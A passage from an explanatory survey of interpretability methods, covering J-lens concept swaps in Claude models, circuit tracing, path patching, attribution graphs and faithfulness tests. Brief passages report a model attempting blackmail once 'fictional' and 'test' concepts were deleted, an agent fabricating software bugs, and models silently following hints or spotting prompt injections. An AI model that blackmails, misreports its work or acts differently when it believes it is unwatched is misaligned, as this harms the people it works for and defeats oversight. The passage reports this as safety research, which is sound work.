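Here vᵢ is the J-lens vector of token i, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, which the researchers approximate with a step-by-step search. The remainder is the activation minus this component.

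To replace a source concept s with a target concept t, Gurnee and colleagues put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t] and compute

c = V⁺h

h_swapped = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The pseudoinverse of V, V⁺, gives the two weights c that bring the weighted sum of v_s and v_t closest to the activation h, and σ swaps these weights. The part of h perpendicular to both vectors does not change.

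Suppose the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2, 0, 5). The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap between the two vectors and gives weights of 2 for "spider" and 0 for "ant". A dot product would give "ant" 1.2 only because of that overlap. Swapping the weights replaces the (2, 0, 0) part of the activation with 0 · (1, 0, 0) + 2 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0). The rest stays the same, so the new activation is (1.2, 1.6, 5).

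The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" at every token, the model's top prediction changed from "8" to "6".

A similar swap changed a rhyme the model had planned. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model ended the next line with "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of that line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

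On 50 two-step factual questions, the researchers replaced the true intermediate with a random one from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### The rest of the activation

A direction found without the lens might have worked just as well, so Gurnee and colleagues also built a probe for each intermediate concept. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split each probe into a J-space component, which typically contained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped concepts along each part while the model answered 90 two-step questions.

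| Direction of the swap | Answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space weights held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept resetting the concept's J-space weights to their values in the unedited run. This prevented later layers from writing the new concept to the J-space, and most of the remainder's effect disappeared. The remainder therefore seems to affect the answer mainly through the J-space. It could still matter in a normal run, because later layers may use it to compute what they write to the J-space.

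### Could the swapped vector contain the answer?

If the vector for "ant" overlapped with the one for "6", replacing "spider" with "ant" could have inserted the answer directly. Swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer should then take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5's successful trials, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

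In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda raises the possibility that "France" and "Paris" share a general "Frenchness" direction. The model could combine this with a "capital city" direction without first working out the country. Swapping "France" would then be about as effective as swapping "Paris" at the same layers. Nanda thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely for Claude. But when his group repeated the two-step test on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris. The Qwen result remains ambiguous until someone repeats the test with harder questions.

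Arithmetic is a better test because the same number can play different roles. To complete "(4+17)*2+7=", a model can compute 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5 raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A vector for "63" that only contained one answer could not have both effects. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" made 70 the top prediction, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

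A method that doesn't use the lens gave the same order for the steps. In Opus 4.5, the researchers estimated a direction for each value from average activations and changed it one layer at a time. With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, changing the first intermediate value flipped the answer around layer 71, changing the second flipped it around layer 79, and changing the final value flipped it only in the last few layers. The J-lens first ranked each value highly at these same depths.

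The account is still incomplete. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. The swap experiments also used only one expression, and the arithmetic results did not replicate on Qwen.

### Results that follow from the definition

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. When they replaced the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This result is partly built into the method, because the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is the direction that tends to make the model output that word. The researchers acknowledge that some such relationship should be expected.

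The same concern applies to their claim that the J-space is privileged for such reports. They split a general vector for each concept into a J-space component, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. In edits of equal size, the J-space component moved the new word into the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens selects directions for their average effect on the model's words, so it is not surprising that those directions affect the words most. The size of the gap was not guaranteed, however, because an average effect may not hold on a particular prompt.

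The definition implies that the "ant" vector should promote "ant", not "6", so it does not predict the spider result. Another experiment is even harder to explain as a simple push towards a word. The model read sentences such as "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron ..." and then had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the "France" vector between layers 38 and 54 made the model more likely to name France, and across 63 such items this mistake became about five times as likely. A control edit of the same size had a much smaller effect.

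If the vector had only promoted the word "France", removing it should have made the word less likely. Removing it between layers 75 and 92 did have that effect. The model apparently uses the concept in earlier layers to rule out the word, and the vector promotes the word only later.

### Tasks that swaps leave unchanged

The same concept can matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" throughout the accompanying question. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and still noticed a French sentence inserted into it. Results were similar across eight passages. The lens showed the language's name about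 equally often in all the tasks, even though the swap affected only some of them.

The researchers conclude that explicit reports and flexible reasoning depend on the J-space, while more automatic processing does not. A simpler explanation is that the "Spanish" vector represents the language's name, which the model doesn't need in order to write Spanish. The edit also left the passage unchanged, so the model could still identify the language from it.

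Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they prompted the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but the reading from a probe for real Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly changed. Across four properties tested this way, text that really had the property moved such probes by three to six standard deviations.

In another test, the model read text with lines of a fixed width. When asked for the width, it answered 46, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When the model was asked only for the number's first letter, the same swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The swap did not change where the model broke the line when continuing the text, but the lens showed no numbers in that case, so the swap probably had little to exchange. The model still broke lines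 at about the right place without any visible count in the J-space, which is better evidence that line breaking does not depend on one.

### Removing J-space content

The researchers also removed whatever was most active in the J-space, without choosing a concept in advance. At each token, they deleted the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors, over a band of layers. They kept the components for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit wouldn't just prevent it from giving its answer. At the strongest of three settings, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Predictions on ordinary text usually changed much less.

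Across 14 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 kept almost all of its accuracy on classifying sentiment, judging grammar, answering multiple-choice exam questions and finding answers in a given text. It did worse than the unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on trivia questions, summaries, translation, analogies, decoding a cipher and writing sonnets.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute this pattern to the J-space's role in flexible reasoning, but the tasks also differ in the kind of output they need. The tasks on which the model still did well mostly require a choice or a copied phrase, while those on which it did worse require new text. J-lens vectors promote words several positions ahead as well as the next one, so deleting them may also remove words the model was about to use. This could explain why performance fell on trivia but not on multiple-choice questions, though both need factual recall. It is a weaker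 explanation for why deletion did less harm on maths problems when the model wrote out its steps, since that also requires new text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps reduces the model's need to hold intermediate results internally.

Deleting particular concepts can also change a model's behaviour. In a blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers deleted the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Nanda considers this result less reliable than the results on single answers. The deletion may only have stopped the model from writing that it suspected a test, and the absence of that statement could then have changed what it did next.

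In another experiment, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when a question interrupted its work. The trained model was also more honest, even without an interruption, about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting 176 J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but left the untrained model at 0.25. The improvement in honesty therefore depended on those vectors, although Nanda points out that many theories could have motivated this kind of training.

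### What failed swaps mean

If many parts of a model use the same representation, one swap should work for many questions. Swapping "France" for "China", for example, should change the capital, the language and the continent. It did, but results varied across 16 types of question, four each about countries, months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of the 48 about countries and none of the 48 about numbers. Doubling the size of the edit raised the total from 76 to 101.

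The formula suggests that some swaps fail because the activation contains little of either vector, so exchanging their weights hardly changes it. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps worked best when the activation was already closely aligned with the source concept's vector. Alignment was highest for countries and lowest for numbers. After most failures, the model still gave its original answer, as expected if the edit was too small. The result for numbers therefore doesn't show that the model computes with them outside the J-space. As the researchers also suggest, the model may represent small numbers along directions other than the J-lens vectors of their tokens.

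The J-lens can miss a representation that a model uses, as Zahedi and colleagues showed on Gemma 3 4B. They swapped one word for another by removing the activation's component along the old word's J-lens vector and adding a chosen multiple of that component's size along the new word's vector. At the best layer, the swap gave the right new answer for 73% of country–capital pairs and 45% of product–company pairs, but at most 1% of antonyms and English–French translations. Copying the word's entire activation from another prompt succeeded for 80% of antonyms and 88% of translations, so the activation contained information that the model used but the J-lens vectors did not capture.

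### Two-step questions on Gemma

Zahedi and colleagues also gave Gemma prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the token "Dallas", the J-lens ranked "Texas" highly from layer 6 of 34. Replacing "Texas" with "California" there, with the new component four times as large as the old one, changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". At the best layers, such swaps succeeded for 92% of pairs of US cities and 98% of pairs of cities elsewhere. Swaps using logit-lens directions succeeded for 38% and 25% of pairs, respectively, and random edits never worked. These figures cover only the questions that Gemma originally answered correctly, a little over half of the total.

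"Texas" was also readable at the last token of the prompt from layer 23 onward, but swapping it there produced the new capital for at most 8% of US pairs and 22% of the others. On the Dallas question, the swap made the model output "California" instead of "Sacramento". The lens correctly identified the state at the last token, but the model had used the state at the city token to compute the capital.

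Successful swaps are harder to interpret for cities outside the US. At the last token, the lens showed the capital at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases. This would fit a memorised link from city to capital, yet swapping the country still redirected 98% of the answers. Either the order of the readings doesn't reliably match the order of the steps, or the swap made the model compute the answer from the country when it doesn't normally need to. A high success rate can't rule out the second possibility, which resembles the dormant pathways described in the previous section.

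The same study found that answers are often readable before a model writes any reasoning. Among questions that Gemma answered correctly when reasoning step by step, the J-lens ranked the final answer first at some position in the prompt for 92% of single-fact questions, 43% of questions combining two facts, 63% of deduction and tracking problems, and 5% of puzzles about putting objects in order. Zahedi and colleagues did not edit these early answers, so it is unclear whether the model used them.

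### Structural tests

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives its most useful readings between about layers 38 and 92. To check whether this range reflects a change in the model and not just in the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly as they varied the mixture. From about layer 38, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is good evidence for a change at that depth, though the change affects the whole activation and not only the J-space.

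They also found that MLPs in these layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some amplification is expected because the lens favours directions with large effects on later layers. In a more informative test, the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads in this range that best relayed J-lens vectors between tokens. They then inserted a concept into the stream and asked the model what it detected. The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, whereas switching off random heads did not reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

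### Nanda's four claims

Nanda separates four claims in the study. The scientific claim is that models have a "cognitive space" that stores some intermediate results. The methodological claim is that both the logit lens and the J-lens can find this space, but the J-lens finds it better. The pragmatic claim is that the J-lens is useful in practice, for example in safety audits. The philosophical claim is that the space resembles the global workspace in a theory of consciousness.

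Nanda accepts the first two, is somewhat persuaded by the third and takes no strong position on the fourth. He thinks the J-space only approximates the cognitive space, and he is not convinced by every detail of the structural tests. His group's results on Qwen 3.6 27B were mixed. Swaps worked on multilingual prompts and slightly changed what the model reported, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and the division into layers was less clear. Nanda's overall assessment seems fair. Together, the spider, arithmetic and avoidance experiments are good evidence that Claude uses some of the concepts the lens shows, but they don't show that the lens finds every step or that every reading is a step.

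Nanda expects the J-lens to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. He was impressed by a case in which Opus 4.5 ignored fabricated search results without saying why. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. He also expects the lens to miss important things and to produce many false positives, either from errors in the method or from people misinterpreting the words.

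Little data exists on how common false positives are. A reader of Nanda's review posted an unreviewed test that used the J-lens to detect when Qwen2.5 7B silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-frequency method scored 0.690, a smaller lead than the tester had required in advance. On control inputs without hints, the lens scored 0.591. The tester calls this chance, but the reported interval (0.532 to 0.659) is entirely above 0.5.

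## From features to circuits

When a model works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, a lens may show "Texas" in the residual stream, and an intervention may show that the model uses this intermediate answer. A circuit for this task is a claim about which heads and neurons wrote "Texas" to the stream, which ones turned it into "Austin", and how they are connected. Neither the lens nor the intervention identifies these heads and neurons.

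### Direct logit attribution

The table in the first section divided each logit of the toy stream among the embedding, attention and the MLP. Direct logit attribution does the same for the gap between two logits. For a component that adds the vector c to the stream,

contribution = (u_Paris − u_Rome) · c

where u is a token's unembedding vector. In the toy stream, u_Paris − u_Rome is (0, 2). The embedding (1, 0) therefore contributes 0, the attention output (0, 2) contributes 4, and the MLP output (1, −1) contributes −2. Together they give the final difference of 2. This is the logit lens applied to one component's output instead of the whole stream.

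The final normalisation multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on all the components, here 0.63. Researchers usually hold the factor at its value from the run, which makes the contributions 0, 2.53 and −1.26. But the factor would change if a component were missing. Deleting the embedding from the final sum leaves (1, 1) and changes the factor to 1, so the difference rises from 1.26 to 2 even though the embedding's contribution was 0.

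Direct logit attribution also misses indirect effects. Suppose again that the toy MLP has one neuron, active only when the second coordinate exceeds 1. Without the attention output, the stream would be (1, 0), the neuron would write nothing, and the two cities would have equal logits. Removing attention therefore lowers the logit difference by 2, although its direct contribution is 4. A head that only changes where later heads attend could have a direct contribution of zero and still be essential.

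### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to trace indirect effects. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the task from the section on interventions. Their second prompt was the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. The effect of one head on a later component takes three steps to measure:

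1. Run both prompts and store all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, holding every head at its original output except the chosen one, which gets its output from the second prompt. Store the input that the later component would now receive.
3. Run the original prompt once more with that stored input, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

The later component can be the final stream, or just the queries, keys or values of another head. Because the other heads stay fixed in step 2, the effect can't travel through them, but it can travel through MLPs. A "direct effect" in path patching therefore differs from direct logit attribution. If the second prompt's attention output in the toy stream is (0, 0), path patching gives attention an effect of 2 instead of 4.

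### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. They first found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. The table lists the groups roughly in the order information passes through them.

| Active at | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
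| The token after the first "John" | Previous token heads | Copy "John" to this token |
| The second "John" | Duplicate token heads and induction heads | Write the position of the first "John" |
| The last token, "to" | S-inhibition heads | Fetch that position and lower the name movers' attention to "John" |
| The last token | Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| The last token | Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
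| The last token | Backup name movers | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token after it, which they can find because the previous token heads have copied "John" to that position.

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the repeated name and its position. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which they had changed the names, the order of the names, or both. The resulting logit difference was approximately

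2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the name is 0 if it is unrelated to the sentence. Position matters more. When only the position was reversed, the formula predicts −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99, so the model usually preferred "John".

Reading the stream helped with only part of this work. To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers took the stream at a name, applied a head's value and output matrices, and unembedded the result. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But the name movers also depend on a signal that carries the position of a repeated name, and a lens would be unlikely to show it because a position is not a word in the vocabulary. The researchers used path patching to find the heads that send this signal.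 Path patching shows only that a head matters and which input it acts through, so they still needed attention patterns and readings of the stream to work out what each head does.

### Testing the circuit

Faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit alone behaves like the model. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

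A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model has two identical mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them will score perfectly on faithfulness. To test completeness, researchers therefore remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and check whether the two still behave alike. The circuit passed when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the original logit difference.

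The full circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference, while a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1. The smaller circuit would have seemed better if judged on faithfulness alone, but removing random heads showed that it was less complete.

The circuit also implies that if the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model wrongly gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but it is still good evidence that duplicate detection plays a role.

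Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs intact in these tests. Removing every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads account for how names move between tokens but not for the whole computation.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% figure depends on how the circuit was tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices researchers make when they ablate parts of a model to test a circuit, such as what value to substitute and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination. Wang's group, for example, defined their circuit by the connections between heads but tested it by replacing whole heads.

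A circuit's score can depend on whether the test replaces whole components or individual connections. Suppose a proposed circuit in the toy stream connects attention and the MLP to the logits, but not attention to the MLP. A test that replaces whole components keeps both, so the logit difference stays at 2 and the circuit scores 100%. A test that replaces connections gives the MLP the attention output from the other prompt, (0, 0), which switches the neuron off. The logit difference then rises to 4, and the circuit scores 200%.

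The direction of the test matters too. Putting the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run lets clean information reach the output through connections outside the circuit. Corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run prevents this.

The replacement values also determine what the circuit has to explain. The three-name sentences have the same grammar as the originals, so replacing a head's output with its average over these sentences preserves the information that a name should come next. The indirect-object circuit therefore only has to explain which name the model chooses. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation, and they found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states how they measured it.

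### From components to learned latents

Attention heads and MLPs are large components that take part in many unrelated tasks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds circuits from smaller learned units instead. Sparse autoencoders aren't ideal for this because they describe an activation but not how an MLP computes its output from its input. A transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input, writing the output as a sum of a few learned directions. Its units, which Anthropic calls features, resemble the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

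In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. With x_ℓ for the stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ for the values of the latents there, and ŷ_ℓ for the predicted MLP output,

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Training minimises the squared prediction error at all layers plus a penalty on active latents. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, about 235 of which are active at each token. Its normalised error is about 22%.

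Errors build up when the transcoder replaces all the MLPs. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement gave the same top token as the original on only half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers left out tokens that the model predicted with more than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, the researchers add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The result reproduces the model's output exactly, but only because they added back the transcoder's errors, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder works the way the model does.

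### Attribution graphs

With these values held fixed, a latent's effect on the input to a later latent is linear. An attribution graph draws each such effect as an edge from a source s to a target t:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's value, and w(s→t) is the sum of all routes from the source to the target through the residual stream and the attention heads. Sources can be latents, token embeddings or error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to predict. Targets are latents and output logits.

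The toy stream can be drawn as a graph in this way. Suppose a latent for the Eiffel Tower has the value 4 at an earlier token. The attention head gives that token a weight of 0.5 and turns the latent's direction into (0, 1), so the head writes 4 · 0.5 · (0, 1) = (0, 2). If we treat the MLP's neuron as another latent, the Eiffel Tower latent has an edge of 2 to the neuron, which subtracts its threshold of 1 and activates with the value 1. The Eiffel Tower latent also has an edge of 4 to the logit difference, and the neuron has an edge of −2 to the logit difference. The graph shows the Eiffel Tower latent's direct effect and its indirect effect through the neuron, but it doesn't show why the head gave the earlier token a weight of 0.5.

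Real graphs can have millions of edges, even for short prompts. The researchers calculate each node's influence on the output along all paths and keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, usually about a tenth of all nodes. They then label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.

Cross-layer latents make graphs simpler but may distort them. On a prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer latents and 3.7 with a separate transcoder at each layer. In another example, the single-layer graph showed a long chain in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other, while the cross-layer graph did not show it. If the model itself uses such a chain, the shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents the computation. Training can produce this distortion because the loss may penalize one latent that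 writes a later result directly less than two latents that compute it in steps.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for the Dallas question, one path went from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to lead to "Austin". Another path went from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas". The researchers then changed the corresponding latents in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "Texas" and activating "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento".

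In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these latents at the line break changed the last word of the second line, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the plan.

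Ameisen's group traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. When they suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is consistent with it keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to itself for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem to be real, but the graph doesn't predict the exact answer when part of one is suppressed.

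Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They also warn against relying on the method for safety audits. It could easily miss the relevant computation, so finding no sign of deception would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Perturbation tests

A graph describes the replacement model, so the connections it shows need to be tested in the original model. Some of these tests are almost certain to succeed. Suppose the graph shows latent A activating B, which activates C. Researchers change A's contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers and hold those outputs fixed. If B reads the stream within that range, its response follows from the same fixed weights that gave the edge from A to B. The test is informative about C and the model's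 answer, because they depend on what the original model does next. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is therefore better evidence than the drop in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas".

The researchers also have a lot of freedom in how they run a test. They usually change groups of latents, choose the layer range with the largest effect, and often have to set latents to negative multiples of their normal values because setting them to zero does too little. They hold attention fixed, so these tests don't show how a change would affect where the model attends.

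More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues deleted every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later latent changed. The graphs' ranking of these effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured ranking (1 is perfect agreement). They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two streams had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The replacement model matched the direction of the changes better than their size. Larger transcoders were slightly less faithful in this test, even though they predicted the MLPs' outputs better. Claims about effects over a few layers are therefore more reliable than claims about effects at the end of a long chain.

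### Missing parts of the graphs

An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs, so tracing stops there. When a model was given a malware request in scrambled text, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show which part of the request had led the model to refuse.

Holding attention fixed can also hide how the model reached its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer "B" to a latent that was active on the correct option. The graph did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step affected the answer by changing where the model attended.

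*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. Because queries and keys are linear in the normalised stream, an attention score can be split into contributions from pairs of latents, one at each token. The difficulty is the number of pairs, which reaches 40,000 for one head's score when each of the two tokens has 200 active latents.

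Inactive latents can also help explain a model's output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When the model answers, the graph omits these latents because they are inactive, even though their suppression is part of why the model answered. A researcher can add them, but must first suspect that they matter.

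### Replications and newer models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced software that makes these graphs for open models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) adds a library for training cross-layer transcoders.

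Training the transcoders still takes the most compute. Ameisen's group estimates that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. Later studies often use a separate transcoder for each layer, which has far fewer parameters for the same number of latents. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for Gemma 3 4B, which processes images as well as text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders to study planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Once the transcoders are trained, computing a graph takes between a few seconds and two minutes.

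*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to image-generating models and tests the graphs by deleting latents in the original models. The median Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.69 for one version of FLUX.1, 0.64 for another, and 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These are somewhat below the 0.72 for language models, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The method seems to work beyond text, with similar limits.

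### Unstable circuits

A circuit can also change with the prompts used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's causal effect varies widely from one input to another. Suppose patching a connection changes the logit difference by 3 on a quarter of prompts and by −1 on the rest. Its average effect is 0, so a method that keeps only connections with a large average effect would leave it out. But if half the prompts in a small sample are of the first kind, the average is 1, and the method might include it.

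Automated methods are also subject to this variation. Many of them save computation by estimating effects from gradients instead of patching each connection, which adds error. Small changes to the data or settings have produced very different circuits. Researchers recommend reporting how stable a circuit is, for example by repeating the search on different samples of prompts.

### Many circuits for one network

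More data would not solve the problem if several circuits fit the model perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They tried both of the usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it, as Wang's group did. With this strategy, they found many different parts of the network that each computed XOR without error on its own, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. The second strategy is to propose an algorithm and search for it in the network, as in the causal abstraction experiments described earlier. The researchers proposed only two algorithms and found each in several places, always with an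 interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its first neuron computes a + b and its second computes a + b − 1, and both replace negative results with 0. The output is the first neuron minus twice the second.

| Inputs a, b | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
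| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If any non-zero value of the first neuron counts as "true", that neuron represents "at least one input is true", and the second neuron removes the case where both are. If only the value 1 counts as "true", the first neuron already represents XOR, and the explanation doesn't need the second neuron. Both interpretations give the right output for every input. Requiring a single threshold to separate "true" from "false" would rule out the second interpretation, but this requirement is an assumption about how networks represent information, like the restriction to linear alignments.

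The experiments show that more than one explanation can get a perfect score on the standard tests. They don't show how many explanations would fit a language model's circuit, because these networks are tiny and perform one simple function. A large model has many more candidate explanations, but its behaviour on varied inputs could also rule out more of them.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation used only to predict or control a model need not be unique. For example, the indirect-object circuit correctly predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause GPT-2 Small to make errors, and that prediction is useful even if another circuit would have led to it too. But a claim that the model uses one particular algorithm also requires evidence against the alternatives.

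## Null models, uniqueness and tests with known answers

Some methods give positive results even on networks that cannot contain what the methods are meant to detect. Sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights had interpretable latents, and Makelov's search found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such cases as one statistical problem. It argues that an explanation of a network is an estimate, so researchers should report its uncertainty and compare it with what the same method finds in a network without the claimed mechanism.

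### A dead salmon and a random BERT

The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. In each of 8,064 small volumes, or voxels, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. Sixteen differed significantly at p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster in the fish's brain cavity.

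A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, so about eight of 8,064 voxels should pass this threshold by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 brain-imaging papers in one journal and 33 of 42 presentations at a conference session had not used this correction.

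*Dead Salmons* repeats the demonstration on a BERT with random weights. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, averages the activations over each sentence, and tests whether the main directions of variation at each layer correlate with the review's sentiment. Some do at p < 0.05, and a simple probe also predicts sentiment better than chance.

The two results probably have different causes. With so many layers and directions, some correlations will pass by chance, and according to the paper, a correction should remove them. But random layers also preserve information about the words, as the sparse autoencoder experiments showed, and a word like "terrible" does predict a bad review.

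The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:
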